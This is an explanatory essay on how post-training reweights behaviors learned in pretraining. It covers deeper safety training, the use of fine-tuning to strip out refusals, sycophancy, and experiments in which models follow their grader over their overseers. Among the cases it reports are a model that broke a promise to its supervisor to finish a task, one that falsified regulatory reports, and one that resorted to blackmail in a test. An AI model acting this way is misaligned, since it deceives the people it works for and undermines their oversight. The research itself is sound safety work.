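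One reply is that developers can train safety more deeply. Qi and colleagues continued training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a response starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses. In tests that started the response with harmful text, the share of harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from 37% to 18% and from 55% to 11%. The model's win rate on ordinary requests dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Bach and colleagues used a different method that also targets later tokens, and cut successful attacks by 96–98% across Llama and Qwen models. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that current training leaves models to judge harm implicitly, and propose an explicit signal for it.

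Qi and colleagues note that their training examples, in which a reply breaks off to refuse, aren't coherent text and that a model would be unlikely to produce them unprompted. Breaking off to refuse is therefore close to a new behavior, yet 256 examples were enough to teach it. Safety training can thus affect behavior deep into a reply while requiring very little information.

The deeper training held up better than the original training when the model was later fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still undo it. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues tried limiting how far fine-tuning can shift the first five tokens of a reply. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 4.6% of harmful requests with this limit and 88.9% without it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose the limit, but nobody can impose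 it on a person who has downloaded the weights.

Under the reweighting formula, how easily later training can remove a behavior depends on the behavior's current odds, regardless of how common it was in the base model. Suppose one base model refuses half of all harmful requests and another almost none, and that training brings both to 99%. With the fine-tuned model as the new starting point, a reward advantage of $9.2\beta$ for complying would reduce either model's refusals to 1%.

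Real networks retain traces of their earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior, trained them away from it until it was about as frequent as before, and then repeated the first stage. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behavior faster, although all started the repeat with similar scores. This held for both safe behavior and emergent misalignment. A model whose misalignment has been trained away can therefore behave like one that was never misaligned, yet need much less training to become misaligned again.

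## What this implies for models trained on human approval

If post-training mostly selects among habits and characters that a model learned from human writing, the model's safety depends on which ones it selects. One hopeful view is that human approval will select good ones, because people often write as if they were trying to do what others want. This is fairly convincing where raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But if raters make predictable mistakes, training can promote a habit of pleasing them, even if that habit was rare in the base model. More reinforcement learning makes this more likely.

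### The hopeful argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A model's abilities and behaviors come from human text.
2. Fine-tuning selects among those behaviors and changes little else.
3. In human text, doing what someone means is a much likelier behavior than winning their approval by any available means.

If all three hold, a model trained on approval should end up doing what its raters intend.

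According to the LessWrong critique *MetaAI*, if the superficial alignment hypothesis were true, a developer could pretrain a model on the whole internet, fine-tune it on a curated set of safe and competent responses, and get a safe, competent question-answering system. *MetaAI* finds this idea appealing but rejects it because a deceptive character could have written the same responses. It suggests that RLHF could in theory avoid the problem, since RLHF no longer trains the model purely to predict text, and reports that RLHF had worked much better on GPT-4 than expected.

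Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are optimistic in their essay *AI is easy to control*. According to Byrnes (2023), they put the risk that future AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Byrnes is much more pessimistic and disputes parts of their case in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

Critics of this kind of optimism worry that training rewards approval and not the intention behind it. A model could come to care about whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task, an idea that *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) traces to Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions Cotra's distinction between a "sycophant" and a "schemer", and Carlsmith's between models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else. Another worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly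 during training and very differently once in use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

### What human text contains

Decent evidence supports the claim that behavior comes from pretraining text. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and Tice and colleagues changed how models would act by changing the text about AI in their training data. But human text also includes flatterers, salespeople, con artists, students who write what the examiner wants to read, and employees who meet their targets without doing the work. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning can bring out bad characters as well as good ones.

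It is hard to say which of these characters a base model favors. The answer depends on how likely each one is given the kind of prompt that developers use in post-training, so counting them across the whole web wouldn't settle it. A coding task with visible tests and a pass mark resembles an exam, and people taking exams often aim for marks. Recent web text also explains how developers train and grade language models, so a base model can learn what a grader is before post-training.

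Even if fine-tuning selects among existing behaviors, developers can't infer from that alone which behavior their examples will select. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT but no reinforcement learning. It had several traits that other models lacked, including resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario and often being confused about the date. Engels and Nanda report that finding and deleting the training examples that show a trait works surprisingly poorly as a remedy.

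They traced the blackmail and the date confusion largely to the teacher model, which wrote the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They do not yet know which features of the examples carry the traits. If a developer can't see blackmail in the training data and still gets a model that blackmails, human raters who approve responses one at a time could easily miss such a trait too.

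### When a slightly better rating wins

The reweighting formula gives a way to test the premise that good intentions start out more likely. According to the formula, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of one behavior over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first behavior's reward minus the second's and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

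Suppose a model can respond to some kind of request in two ways. It can give the answer the rater would want after checking everything carefully, or it can give whichever answer will impress the rater most. The starting model gives the careful answer 100 times as often. Raters, who have limited time, prefer the impressive answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2, so after training

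$$\frac{P(\text{impressive})}{P(\text{careful})}=\frac{1}{100}\times e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

The two become equally likely when $\beta=0.2/\ln 100\approx 0.043$. The table gives the share of impressive answers among the two, for a habit that starts out 100 times rarer than careful answering and for one that starts out 10,000 times rarer:

| β | Odds grow by a factor of | Share if 100 times rarer | Share if 10,000 times rarer |
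|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.5% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 490 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The starting model's habits largely decide the outcome when the penalty is strong, while the ratings decide it when the penalty is weak. Making the bad habit 100 times rarer in the starting model only halves the value of $\beta$ at which it takes over, from 0.043 to 0.022.

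By the same calculation, the hopeful argument holds when raters don't prefer the careless answer. If they like both answers equally, the multiplier is 1 and the careful answer stays 100 times as likely, however weak the penalty. If they can spot the impressive but careless answer and mark it down, training makes it even rarer. Problems arise only when raters consistently prefer the wrong answer, which probably happens more often as models take on work that raters can't easily check.

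The formula treats each prompt separately, so an ideally trained model could give careful answers where raters are reliable and merely impressive ones elsewhere, and still get excellent ratings overall. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so either behavior may spread to prompts where it was never rewarded.

### Sycophancy

The best-known habit of this kind is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to approve of flattery, such a reward would be expected to increase it, although the update also changed other things.

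Sycophancy can grow even if raters don't like agreement. Soubki and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, yet it learned to follow users' wrong suggestions. Each question had four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. If the model is unsure of the sum, copying a suggestion that is right 50% of the time doubles its chance of a reward. The model learned to do this from only 1,600 training questions, with eight attempts at each.

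To distinguish deference from bad arithmetic, Soubki and colleagues asked each of 512 test questions twice, suggesting a different wrong option each time. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other wrong option.

They also built a simpler simulation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Reward depended only on a response's quality, not on an extra trait that some responses had. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. It could not become more common if no response had it. This fits the probability reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it is little reassurance about sycophancy, because human text contains many examples of people agreeing with whoever is judging them.

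Soubki and colleagues' language model was already fine-tuned when they started, and their result doesn't tell us how sycophantic today's much larger assistants are.

### Models that follow the grader

A sycophantic model might have learned only a habit of agreeing, while a reward-seeking model uses the more general strategy of representing its grader (the program or person that scores its outputs) and doing what it expects the grader to reward. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

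Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, which described what the grader liked and what some other authority liked. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and the company's leadership preferred another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in style $f$, the gap between the copies is

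$$R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{leadership dislikes } f)-R(\text{grader dislikes } f,\ \text{leadership likes } f).$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the opposing authority. The opposing authority is needed because a model told only about the grader might infer that users share the grader's taste, and write in that style to suit them.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller or mixed on the other two. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against company leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law, so the models had not simply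 become more responsive to authority in general.

The method also worked when the choice was about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the opposite. These are the rates at which the models broke their promise:

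| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it was trained on any of these documents. It kept its promise reliably only after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

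Sometimes a model stated its reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late checkpoint that had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should ignore the user, and answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose training goals they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests the gap correctly identified the target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

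This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about where that tendency came from, because the earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning and the team did not test the base model. The documents also described an automatic code grader, so the result doesn't by itself show that a model trained on human ratings would treat its raters the same way. And since the run had no safety training, the released o3 may behave differently.

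The effect may also depend on the model. For a course project in December 2026, vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find it. Perhaps Olmo had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or perhaps the documents changed its behavior less. A single failed replication on a different model isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

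Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

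### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

A tendency to think about graders is probably rare in a base model, so it needs some advantage to become common. One possible advantage is that it helps with almost every kind of task. Suppose a training run makes 10,000 updates, divided evenly among 100 kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind can be reinforced in at most 100 updates, while working out what the grader checks and supplying it can be reinforced in all 10,000.

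Arguments of this kind are mostly qualitative. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favors reward-seeking.

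The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that sufficiently diverse training can produce reward-seeking even when it is rare at the start. On a log-log plot of training diversity against the starting probability of reward-seeking, the boundary between training that ends in reward-seeking and training that doesn't is nearly a straight line. So each time the starting probability falls by a factor of ten, multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor offsets the drop.

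However, doing what the user means also works across environments. Varied training should favor it over narrow tricks for the same reason, and it presumably starts out far more common than reward-seeking. Variety alone therefore doesn't decide between the two general strategies. They earn different rewards only where the grader's judgment departs from what the developers want, so any advantage for reward-seeking has to come from flaws in the grading. Redwood Research adds that reward-seeking is only one of several similar motives that training might produce, and argues that some of the others are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

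### Staying close to the base model

The KL penalty in RLHF exists partly to keep models from drifting far from where they started, but developers can weaken it or leave it out, as they often do in RLVR. With the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use, the impressive answers in the earlier example would make up only 7% of the total after one round of training. But developers may also train in several rounds, starting each from the previous round's model. Five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ multiply the odds of an impressive answer as much as a single round at 0.02, raising the share of such answers from 1% to 99.5%.

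Reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of versions by SFT and by reinforcement learning using GRPO with no KL penalty. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their other abilities and moved less far from the original model in KL divergence.

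Four training methods were compared on the science questions to find the cause. Training on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, gave results like GRPO's. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside sources gave results like SFT's. The results depended on whether the model learned from text it had written itself, and the training algorithm as such seems to matter little. In a small image-recognition task, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model did even better than reinforcement learning.

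Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\ \text{always rewarded}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

which is the policy closest to the starting model $\pi_0$ among all those that always earn the reward. If the network can represent any distribution, this policy is just the starting model with every unrewarded response removed. Its divergence from the starting model is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of responses that earned the reward at the start.

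The theorem supports the premise that fine-tuning selects among existing behaviors and changes little else. But the nearest policy that always wins approval may not be one anybody wanted. For example, a model might respond to users' business plans with honest criticism 90% of the time and flattery 10% of the time, while raters approve only of the flattery. The nearest policy that always wins approval would then flatter every user, and its divergence from the starting model on these prompts would be $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats. If such prompts make up 1% of the total and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.023 nats. A model can therefore stay very close to its starting point overall and still be completely unreliable on questions where raters disapprove of honesty.

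Shenfeld and colleagues measured how well the models kept old abilities, but did not measure whether they kept good intentions. They also say it is unknown whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds in frontier-scale models.

### How much reinforcement learning is too much

With light training and a firm penalty, the starting model's existing behaviors dominate, and the hopeful argument is strongest. Heavy reinforcement learning allows more time for small rating advantages to add up. It also creates more chances for rare strategies to appear during training, which they must do before they can spread.

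*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests how rare a behavior can be in pretraining text before reinforcement learning fails to strengthen it. It uses games in which a key usually works but an agent sometimes does better by switching to a hammer. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions in the pretraining text, nine out of ten runs with small groups of samples learned to switch. Reinforcement learning then closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened the habit of using the key.

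This limits the $\beta$ calculation, because a bad strategy that never turns up in training can't receive the better ratings it would get. But this protection is only partial. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its chance of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because it had learned to switch under other rules. Similarly, a model could learn to please graders on tasks where that is common, then start doing so on tasks where it had never tried to.

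Long training can also make a model's motives harder to read. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, models sometimes reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training or in a safety evaluation. Such a model may also recognize a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them.

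The same process can strengthen good habits if developers reward them. In 2026 OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary post-training run. This training used realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. The resulting model scored higher on a range of alignment tests, including measures of truthfulness. A reward-seeking model would also do well on many such tests if it recognized what they were for, so the higher scores don't establish why the model behaves well.

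Two kinds of work follow from this. Geodesic focuses on the model just before heavy reinforcement learning, when pretraining and light SFT have set the initial probabilities of the behaviors that later training will reweight. Højmark and colleagues want developers to test for reward-seeking at checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model. Once a model reliably anticipates its grader, penalizing bad behavior may only teach it more about what the grader penalizes.
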